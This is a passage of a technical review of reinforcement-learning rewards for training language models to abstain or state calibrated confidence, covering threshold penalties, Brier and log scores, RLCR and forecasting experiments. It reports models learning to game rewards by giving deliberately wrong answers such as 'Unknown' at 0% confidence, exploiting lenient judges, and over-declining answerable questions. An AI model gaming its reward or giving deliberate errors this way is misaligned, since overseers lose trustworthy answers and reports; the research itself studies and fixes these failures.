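p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Answering raises the expected score when the belief p exceeds the threshold t and lowers it when p is below t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. A threshold of zero is the same as ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

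With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering and should decline. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but 2 belongs to a threshold of two-thirds. The slip would matter to a model that is 70% sure, which gains 0.1 by answering under a penalty of 2 and loses 0.2 under a penalty of 3.)

Exam boards have long used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues mention several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. On a five-option question, a quarter-point penalty sets the threshold at 20%, so a blind guess has an expected score of zero.

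The threshold reward is a proper scoring rule for one bit, whether the model's belief exceeds t. The model reports that bit by answering or declining, and the honest choice always has at least as high an expected reward as the other. The rule isn't strictly proper for the full probability. In the graph from the first section, the best expected reward is zero up to t and then rises in a straight line to 1. At a threshold of 75%, beliefs of 76% and 99% both lie on that line, so the model does best by answering in either case and gets no extra reward for stating its belief more exactly. It can therefore give its 76% answers in the same tone as its 99% answers without losing any reward.

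The arithmetic also assumes an accurate grader, and a lenient one brings back part of the incentive to bluff. Many benchmarks use a language model to compare answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which such judges sometimes passed long but incorrect solutions. With a threshold of 75%, if the judge accepts one wrong answer in ten, the confidence at which answering breaks even falls to (0.75 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 72%. If the judge accepts three in ten, it falls to 64%.

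### From many thresholds to the Brier score

Grading with a single threshold tests only whether the model's confidence is above or below that threshold. Averaging the score over all thresholds tests confidence across the whole range, and with the right weights, the result is the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation.

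Multiplying the threshold reward by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong answer, and 0 for abstaining. Because 1 − t is positive, the model should still answer exactly when p exceeds t. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for answering is y − t.

Now let the model state a probability q, and let a simple rule give its answer whenever t is at most q and withhold it otherwise. Thresholds above q contribute nothing. If every threshold between 0 and 1 counts equally, the average reward is the integral of y − t from t = 0 to t = q:

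qy − q²/2.

Doubling this gives 2qy − q². Since y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the expression can be rearranged as

y − (q − y)².

The first term depends only on whether the answer was right, and the second is the negative of the Brier score. If a model has probability p of being right by its own estimate and states a confidence of q, its expected reward by that estimate is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q = p. For a model that is 70% sure of its answer, the expected reward is 0.49 if it states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

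The factor of 1 − t keeps the scores bounded. Without it, the average score is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This version is also strictly proper, but a wrong answer stated with full confidence scores minus infinity, because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1.

Weighting the thresholds differently produces a different scoring rule, as Schervish's result about mixtures of decisions implies. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, get the same Brier reward by weighting all thresholds equally. They then weight each threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which emphasizes thresholds near 0 and 1, and get a version of the log score. They cut off the extremes of the scale so that no single answer can receive an infinite penalty.

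### Experiments with a fixed penalty

In theory, a model should stop abstaining if abstaining earns no more reward than a wrong answer, and it should abstain more often as the reward for abstaining rises. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models were trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and makes the ones with higher reward more likely. Both of the main rewards gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first also gave −1 for abstaining, which puts the break-even belief at zero, and the second gave 0, which puts it at 50%.

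The researchers tested the models on four sets of factual questions, including CRAG, with and without documents from a search. These are the results for Llama with documents, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | CRAG: right | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: declined | All four: right | All four: wrong | All four: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
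| Abstention earns −1 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Abstention earns 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Right-or-wrong training almost eliminated abstention, even though nearly half of the model's answers were wrong. Across the four sets, the three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers by 8 points and the share of wrong answers by 29. If the two trained models could answer roughly the same questions correctly, about one in five of the extra refusals replaced a right answer, well under the 50% at which answering would have been better than declining.

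This happens because GRPO compares responses within a group. Suppose the model samples two responses, one false and one "I don't know". Under the first reward, both get −1, so GRPO favors neither. Under the second, the abstention earns more and becomes more likely. When a group contains a right answer, an abstention earns less than that answer. Wei and colleagues found that during training with the three-valued reward, abstention rose in groups where every other response was wrong and fell in groups where at least one was right.

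A common alternative is to teach the model by example to decline. The researchers labelled a question as unknown if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, and fine-tuned the model to reply "I don't know" to such questions. For Qwen without documents, this cut wrong answers from 61% to 11%, but it also cut right answers from 23% to 10%. The three-valued reward did much better overall, with 13% wrong and 19% right. For Llama with documents, teaching by example left 49% of answers wrong.

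The reward didn't stop the bluffing completely. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, Llama without documents still answered about a quarter of the questions and got only a third of those right. It would have scored higher under its training reward if it had declined those too.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the reward at +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varied the reward for "I don't know". They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The table's second column applies the break-even formula to each "I don't know" reward.

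| Payment for "I don't know" | Break-even belief | Granite: right / wrong / declined (%) | Qwen: right / wrong / declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The results follow the formula closely. With four options, a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so no question is worth declining when the reward for declining is −0.5, and neither model declined any. Granite's jump between the second and third rows also fits the formula. Before training, it got 47% of the questions right. A model with that accuracy and no idea which of its answers were right would do best to answer everything at a break-even belief of 37.5% and nothing at 50%. Granite came close to doing that, and it declined every question at 65%. Qwen started at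 67.5% accuracy and was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the last row, it answered 58% of the questions and got 82% of those right. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

The same rewards for declining failed on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, Granite responded "I don't know" in only about 3 of 10,000 cases, and GRPO can't reinforce a response that the model doesn't produce. After training with a reward of −0.25 for declining, Granite got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and never declined.

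Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model on medical questions, with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, Granite declined 39% of the mathematics problems. Compared with the run that declined nothing, its right answers fell by 31 percentage points, to 35%, while its wrong answers fell by only 8 points, to 26%. The model seems to have learned from the random replacements to say "I don't know", but not when to say it.

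### Experiments with a stated threshold

Training a model with a fixed penalty for wrong answers teaches it only one level of caution. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold in the prompt instead, so that the same model answers more readily at 10% than at 90%. They call the goal *behavioural calibration*, meaning that at each threshold the model answers when its chance of being right is above that threshold and declines otherwise. An examiner can check this by counting right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

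Wu and colleagues tried to train a model directly to adjust how often it declines to a stated threshold. They drew a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each mathematics problem, stated it and the matching penalty in the prompt, and trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model declined about as often whatever the threshold. It declined too often even at a threshold of zero, where declining can never score better than answering, and still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 100%. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning a consistent strategy while the threshold kept changing.

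He and colleagues reproduced the failure and traced it largely to the training algorithm, GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group of responses by their standard deviation. If half the responses in a group are wrong and half are refusals, this division makes the training signal the same whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The penalty's size has some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and such groups were rare.

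They removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds as training went on, to keep the largest penalties from outweighing everything else. They trained Qwen3 4B on 30,000 mathematics and general knowledge questions, with thresholds from 0 to 0.9, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with right-or-wrong rewards, the TruthRL reward or the earlier method hardly changed as the threshold rose.

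The model had therefore learned to use the number in the prompt, though its 81% accuracy fell short of the 90% requested. In a finer test on AIME problems, the researchers raised the threshold one percentage point at a time and sampled each problem 1,024 times at every step. Refusals increased steadily, even beyond the range used in training. At low thresholds, the model dropped many wrong answers while keeping nearly all the right ones. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, only slightly less than the 58.2% for a model trained with right-or-wrong grading.

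It did much worse on obscure facts. The 4B model could answer fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, so it should have declined nearly all of them. Its average reward, with the 1 − t weighting, was −0.11. This was better than the −0.21 from right-or-wrong training but worse than the 0 it would have scored by declining every question. A 30B model did no better, at −0.13. The researchers ran each training set-up only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

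Meanwhile, Wu and colleagues had instead asked the model to state a confidence with its answer, trained it with the averaged reward, and applied the threshold afterwards. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, with a cut-off at 50% confidence, the trained model either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one 78% of the time, against 39% for the same model after ordinary right-or-wrong training. Declining every problem would have scored about 60%. Without abstention, accuracy was 40% after the confidence training and 36% after the ordinary training, so the confidence training hadn't reduced the model's problem-solving ability.

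When thresholds let the models decline to answer, the ratio of right to wrong answers improved by 0.80 on a logarithmic scale for this 4B model and by 0.21 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which solved far more of the problems. The comparison favours the small model somewhat, because it was trained in this exact skill on mathematics, while GPT-5 was only prompted to give its confidence.

Some of the skill the model learned on proofs carried over to factual questions, which it hadn't seen in training. On SimpleQA, the gain rose from 0.07 before training to 0.41 after. But the model knew only 6% of the answers, and it chose correctly between answering and declining on just 54% of the questions. Declining every question would have been the right choice 94% of the time.

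Since the averaged reward is a mixture of the threshold rewards, the two approaches should give similar results when training works. He and colleagues compared their method with a model trained on the Brier-type reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which answered only when its stated confidence reached a cut-off. Averaged over all questions and thresholds, the stated-confidence method earned slightly more at 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214) and slightly less at 30 billion (0.236 against 0.261). One practical difference was that the stated confidences were all multiples of 10%, so moving the cut-off from 72% to 78% would not change which questions the model answered.

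### Whose threshold?

A fixed penalty treats a wrong answer as equally bad for every user, compared with no answer. Someone trying to recall a film title might welcome a guess with a 30% chance of being right, which corresponds to a penalty of about 0.43. A pharmacist checking a dose might want 99%, a penalty of 99. A model trained to answer only when it is at least 50% confident will withhold guesses that the first person would welcome and give the pharmacist answers that are too uncertain to use. Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question, the application and the user.

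The objection applies to tests as well. If a test's penalty for errors is undisclosed, only a model that is always right can be best under every possible penalty. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct gains 0.4 points on average under a penalty of 1 and loses 2 under a penalty of 9, so the ranking of a bold model and a cautious one with identical knowledge can reverse when the penalty changes. Developers would have good reason to dispute whichever penalty the examiner chose.

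Kalai and colleagues reply that examiners should state the penalty with each question. A model that can adapt may then be best at every threshold, and even a somewhat arbitrary threshold gives a fair comparison. In their *Nature* article, they call this an "open rubric" and recommend it for established benchmarks because separate hallucination tests rarely make it onto leaderboards. They also tested it on SimpleQA questions. The accompanying code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, collects the answers given without a rubric only once and rescores them for each penalty, since an unstated penalty can't affect a model's answers.

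Mohamadi and colleagues argue in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) that a model of limited capacity can't be optimal for every penalty at once, and they trained a separate model for each. The October 2026 results count against the strong form of this claim, since a 4B model did change its behaviour with the threshold. But that model missed its targets by a wide margin on obscure facts, so a weaker form may still hold.

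Users can choose how much confidence to require of an answer if the prompt sets a threshold, or if the model states its confidence and they compare it with their own threshold. But they still have to know what threshold they want, and most questions to a chatbot don't specify one. The developer's default then applies, and a default of zero is equivalent to the old right-or-wrong reward.

Three possible marks are also too few for many honest answers. Kalai and colleagues call the choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". In their example, a model asked for a person's birthday may have little idea of the day but good reason to say "sometime in autumn". A grader that requires an exact date must mark this reply as either an error or an abstention. If it counts as an abstention, it earns no more than "I don't know", although it gives the user more information. Encouraging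 such replies would require partial credit for true but vague answers, and someone would have to decide how much credit each degree of vagueness earns.

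## Rewards that score a stated confidence

A reward for declining to answer trains a model only to judge whether its confidence is above or below a threshold. To train it at every level of confidence, developers can ask for a probability with each answer, such as "1869, 70%", and score that probability as they would a weather forecast.

Unlike a weather forecaster, the model can influence the event it forecasts, because it forecasts whether its own answer is correct. It could give a clearly wrong answer with 0% confidence, such as "1066, 0%", and the forecast would be certain to be accurate.

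If the Brier score is the only reward, "1066, 0%" is the better reply. The honest reply has an expected reward of −0.21, while the deliberate error gets 0. Even an answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.05. In the graph from the first section, the best expected Brier reward, −p(1 − p), is a U-shaped curve that reaches zero at both ends. A weather forecaster's belief fixes their position on the curve, but a model can move along it by changing its answer. The model can nearly always reach zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, though it can rarely find one that is certainly correct.

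Models do learn this exploit in training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues took a model already trained to answer questions with right-or-wrong rewards and continued training it with the Brier score alone. It ended up giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) were perfect. Tan and colleagues saw the same collapse on four datasets with both the Brier and log scores, and accuracy never exceeded 0.03%.

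### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to reward correctness too. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

Averaging threshold rewards in the previous section gave this same formula. With a stated confidence of 70%, a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one earns −0.49.

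If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports that confidence, its average reward is p², which is the average correctness reward of p minus an average Brier penalty of p(1 − p).

If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it with an honest confidence earns p² on average. This reward rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating that answer's true probability. If 1869 has a 70% chance of being right and 1859 has a 20% chance, an honest reply earns an average of 0.49 for 1869 and 0.04 for 1859. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns nothing.

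The correctness reward is only just large enough to favor a model's best answer over a deliberate error. If the developers doubled the Brier penalty, the expected reward for an honest report would be p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. A model whose best answer had a 40% chance of being right would expect −0.08 from giving it, but could get 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

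### Why the log score fails

Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score gives an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

for an honest report. The table compares the three rewards.

| Chance that the answer is right | RLCR | Brier penalty doubled | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
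| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the log score, the expected reward is negative when the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, so a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward. Below about 27%, the expected reward is even higher for an answer less likely to be right than for a more likely one.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let C(q, 1) and C(q, 0) be the penalties for right and wrong answers at a stated confidence q, and let λ be the payment for being right. If the penalties come from a proper scoring rule, a more probable answer always earns at least as much as a less probable one exactly when

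C(p, 1) − C(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p from 0 to 1.

In other words, a right answer must earn at least as much in total as a wrong one at every stated confidence. This follows from the tangents in the first section. The slope of the best expected reward at p is what a right answer earns minus what a wrong answer earns when the model reports p, so the curve never falls if that difference is never negative.

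For the Brier score, the left-hand side is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is enough. A larger λ does shrink the problem, though. With λ = 5, a deliberate error would earn more reward on average than the best available answer only when that answer had less than about a 2% chance of being right.

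Tan and colleagues extend the result to rewards in which the bonus for correctness varies with the stated confidence. If the reward is proper, it's enough to check the condition at the lowest confidence the model may state. This suggests repairing the log score by ruling out confidences very close to zero. When they multiply the log score by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, the condition holds for every confidence above 1/203.

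*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves a wider margin between right and wrong answers. The reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus half the Brier penalty, so a right answer always scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most −1. Confidence is measured as the average probability of the tokens in the response, so the model doesn't have to state a number.

### When models use the exploit

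Damani and colleagues first tested the log score on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer "−1" with 0% confidence if it was really unsure. After training with the log score, the model gave that answer nearly every time and got nothing right. After training with RLCR's Brier penalty, it predicted 34% of the draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02.

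This shows that the model will use the exploit when the prompt allows it. The researchers found no such behaviour when they trained with the log score on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below the 62.1% with the Brier penalty.

Tan and colleagues did find it in ordinary questions. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, on a version of HotpotQA with two of each question's paragraphs removed at random, which made some questions much harder. These are the model's accuracies by difficulty.

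| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty made the model lose about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected from the arithmetic. The log score, which has a higher break-even point, reduced accuracy more. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. With the scaled-down log score, accuracy stayed close to that of right-or-wrong training.

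The theory doesn't predict how far the exploit spreads. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to about zero with either the doubled Brier penalty or the log score, although right-or-wrong training had produced correct answers to about half of the easy problems. Perhaps the model's chances of answering correctly were below the break-even point early in training, and it couldn't improve once it stopped trying. On the original HotpotQA, with no paragraphs missing, accuracy hardly changed. Damani and colleagues also kept both relevant paragraphs in their HotpotQA test, so that test wouldn't have revealed a model that gave up only when information was missing. They suggest that the exploit depends on the data and the model's size.

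### Calibration after training

Training that scores answers as right or wrong tends to push a model's confidence to the top of the scale. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training raised Qwen3 8B's average confidence on competition math from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

To compare RLCR with a right-or-wrong reward, Damani and colleagues used each to train the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them. They asked the RLCR model to reason, answer, write a short analysis of what might be wrong, and then state its confidence. They asked the right-or-wrong model for its confidence only at test time. They tested both models on HotpotQA and on six question sets that neither had trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

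| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: Brier | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: ECE | Unfamiliar: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Right-or-wrong training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong training plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

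The second row matches what a model would score if it claimed 100% confidence every time. The model in that row got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, so claiming 100% on all of them would give it an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37. Nearly all its actual stated confidences were between 90% and 100%. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

The classifier in the third row is a second 7B model that predicts whether the first model's answers are right. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but did worse on the unfamiliar questions, where RLCR's error, 0.21, was still large. Averages can also be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, where every method got about 90% right, the right-or-wrong model looked well calibrated because it gave every answer a confidence of 85% to 100%.

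These rewards score the stated confidence as the probability that the checker will accept the answer. On HotpotQA, the checker accepted only exact matches with the answer key. If an answer is certain to be true but has a 10% chance of being rejected for its wording, the model earns the most reward on average by stating 90% confidence.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison on three models and found a less favourable trade-off between accuracy and calibration. After training on mathematics, RLCR was less accurate on mathematics than right-or-wrong training, by 0.6 points for Qwen3 8B, 2 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 7 points for a Llama model. Calibration improved in every case, and on unfamiliar tasks ECE fell from around 0.5 to between 0.20 and 0.28. The theorem guarantees only that the most probable answer earns the most under RLCR, so a model may still learn to find good answers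 more slowly while it is also learning to state its confidence.

Lee and Lee tried to improve on RLCR by asking the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. They penalise the squared gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and the square of the confidence in the reasoning when it's wrong. This reduced ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5 7B and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

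However, the combined reward isn't proper. The model can reduce the extra penalties by lowering its stated confidence in both its reasoning and its answer. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best to state about 58%. Smaller weights would reduce the distortion. An incentive to over-hedge can improve measured calibration when a model is otherwise overconfident, but it doesn't fully explain the calibration results. Lee and Lee also tested a version with only the penalty for wrong answers, and its ECE was 0.15. In that version, the model can avoid the penalty by setting its confidence in its reasoning to zero, so stating an honest confidence in the answer still earns the highest reward.

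### Training only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to stop the reward from affecting the answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the log score with no reward for correctness, which should encourage deliberate errors. But the model generated its answer first, and training treated that answer as part of the prompt and adjusted only the confidence that followed. The model therefore couldn't gain reward by choosing a wrong answer.

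*Rewarding Doubt* trained Llama 3 8B to answer trivia questions from TriviaQA and state its confidence from 0 to 10, using the log score as the reward. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The log score gives an infinite penalty for a wrong answer at 100% confidence or a right answer at 0%, so 0 was treated as 0.1% and 10 as 99.9%. The model has to round its confidence to fit the scale, and the log score favors rounding down near the top, so the model should choose 10 over 9 only when it is at least 98% sure.

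The results on other questions were mixed. ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but did not improve on CommonsenseQA, where it went from 0.28 to 0.29. On both, the trained model was better at giving higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

This method can't improve the answers, so developers who want better reasoning have to train for it separately, and the order of training may matter. Damani and colleagues tried a similar method, starting from the model they had already trained with right-or-wrong rewards and applying the Brier score only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that the earlier training may have left the model's outputs too uniform to be a good starting point.

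In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) also held the answers fixed, but replaced the right-or-wrong outcome with an estimate of the model's uncertainty. They sampled several answers to each question and calculated an entropy, a measure of how much the answers' meanings varied. They then used questions with known answers to convert that entropy into a probability of error. The reward fell as the absolute gap between the model's stated uncertainty and this probability grew.

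This reward penalizes the absolute gap between the model's stated confidence and a target probability, so the model does best by matching the target. The same penalty would be improper if the target were a 0 or 1 outcome. On trivia questions like those in training, ECE was 7% with this reward and 16% with the Brier score. On school mathematics, it was 3% with this reward and 33% with the Brier score. Confidences trained with either reward separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, so the gain came from confidence levels that were closer to actual accuracy.

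This test covered one model. If the model repeats the same misconception in every sample, its answers don't vary, so the target uncertainty is low and the reward teaches the model to be confident in the misconception.

### Confidence in several answers

When information is missing, one answer with one confidence level may not convey what a model knows. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to give three different answers, each with a confidence level. The reward was the number of right answers minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward. This rises with p, so the model can't increase its expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

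On a medical diagnosis task where several diagnoses could be right, ECE for the first answer was 0.01, compared with 0.16 for a model trained to give three answers without a confidence reward. ECE was much worse on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, at 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Only one answer could be right there, and fewer than 30% of the sets of three included it, so the model's total confidence in its three answers should usually have been low. The model tended to make the three confidences add up to 100%, and training didn't correct this.

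### Judging the case or learning an average

As the first section showed, a low calibration error doesn't prove that a model can judge individual answers. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, a model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have had a Brier score of about 0.235. The model trained with right-or-wrong rewards scored 0.37, and the model trained with RLCR scored 0.21. Learning to state the average accuracy could therefore account for about 0.135 of the 0.16 improvement, leaving about 0.025 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

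The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures this skill more directly. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that always states the same number gets 0.5. On HotpotQA, the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards scored 0.50, and the model trained with RLCR scored 0.69. The RLCR model also stated confidences across the scale, and its answers were right more often when its stated confidence was higher.

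The model's stated confidence also depended on the particular solution. It was usually similar across 16 sampled analyses of the same solution, but varied more across 16 new solutions to the same question. This suggests that the model was responding to something in its work as well as to the type of question.

RLCR's results were less encouraging in Lee and Lee's repetition with Qwen2.5 7B, where it had an AUROC of 0.58 on mathematics and 0.54 on unfamiliar tasks, with Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.28. A model that always states 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25 on any test, so the Qwen model's stated confidence gave a user very little help in choosing which answers to check. The Llama model did better, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.64.

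One cause may be that models try too few different confidence values during training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that confidences trained with proper scores collapse to a handful of values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models sampled few distinct confidences per question when trained with RLCR and similar rewards. As training continued, their Brier scores and ECE improved but their AUROC got worse, as one would expect if they were learning an average. Fine-tuning the models before reinforcement learning doubled the number of distinct values and improved all three measures.

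The written analysis seems to help a little. Without it, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the right-or-wrong model reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered far more than the prompt. Damani and colleagues also trained classifiers to judge answers from the models' written output, with RLCR's stated confidences removed. Small classifiers did better with RLCR's output than with the right-or-wrong model's, but a 7B classifier did about equally well with either. The analysis may therefore make doubts easier to spot, but most of what it adds could be found by a capable reader in the solution itself.

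The model may already have information about whether its answers are correct before this training begins. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a small classifier on Llama's internal activations and reached an ECE of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA. Their trained model's stated confidence had about the same ECE and an AUROC of 0.86, up from 0.59 before training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model's internal states. Before training, the model mostly gave high confidence to both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, it gave low confidence to most of its errors, and the researchers attribute the change to the model getting better at putting an existing signal into words.

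### From numbers to ordinary prose

Most chatbot answers don't end with a percentage, and the rewards in this section don't directly train a model to hedge accurately in its prose. RLCR's reward depends only on the answer and the number in the confidence field, so writing "certainly" instead of "probably" doesn't change the reward.

Training could still affect the wording indirectly, if the model learns a general habit of expressing its uncertainty. There is some evidence that calibration transfers between formats. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model to give one answer at a time, then asked it for lists of answers with a confidence for each. Its ECE on the lists was 0.18, compared with 0.53 before training. But the model still gave its confidence as numbers on the same scale, and neither this test nor the RLCR experiments measured the accuracy of hedges in prose.

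*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models used hedges inaccurately by default and improved only with explicit prompting or fine-tuning on examples. On one set of factual questions, a model fine-tuned to hedge expressed its confidence more accurately than models that stated a number. Models can therefore express confidence accurately in words, but developers probably have to train them directly to do so.

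To apply a scoring rule to confidence expressed in words, they would need to convert the words into probabilities. The same work did this by averaging people's judgements of how confident a sentence sounds, and notes that those judgements vary widely. If one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%, no use of the word is calibrated for both.

Showing users the number avoids this ambiguity, but *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may rely too heavily on a precise figure even when a model is well calibrated on average. It adds that stated confidence may reflect learned ways of speaking more than internal uncertainty.

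## Rewards for forecasting real events

A model that forecasts whether its own answer is right can improve the forecast by changing the answer. It can't do this when developers ask about an event that somebody else has specified, such as whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire before 1 March. The model can only state a probability, and the outcome then settles the question, much as it did for Brier's weather forecasters.

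### Training on resolved events

Waiting months for each reward would make training very slow, so researchers use events that have already happened and hide the results from the model. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) froze a collection of news articles at a set date and automatically generated yes-or-no questions about what came next. The model in training was given only material published by that date. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determined the outcomes from later news. It was not shown the forecasts, so they couldn't influence the outcomes it recorded. All the events resolved after the trained model's knowledge cutoff, so it couldn't have memorised the results.

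The reward was the log score. It needs no bonus for correctness here, because the model gives only a probability, with no separate answer that it could get wrong on purpose. Under the Brier score, an honest forecast of 20% has an expected penalty of 0.16, which the model can't reduce by switching to an easier question.

The problem returns when the model has to name the outcome itself. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models to answer questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, giving a name and a probability. With the RLCR reward, the model replied "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. RLCR rewards a guess only slightly more than that reply, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05², or 0.0025. When the researchers added a further point for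 a right answer, the expected reward for the same guess rose to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" replies fell to about 4%.

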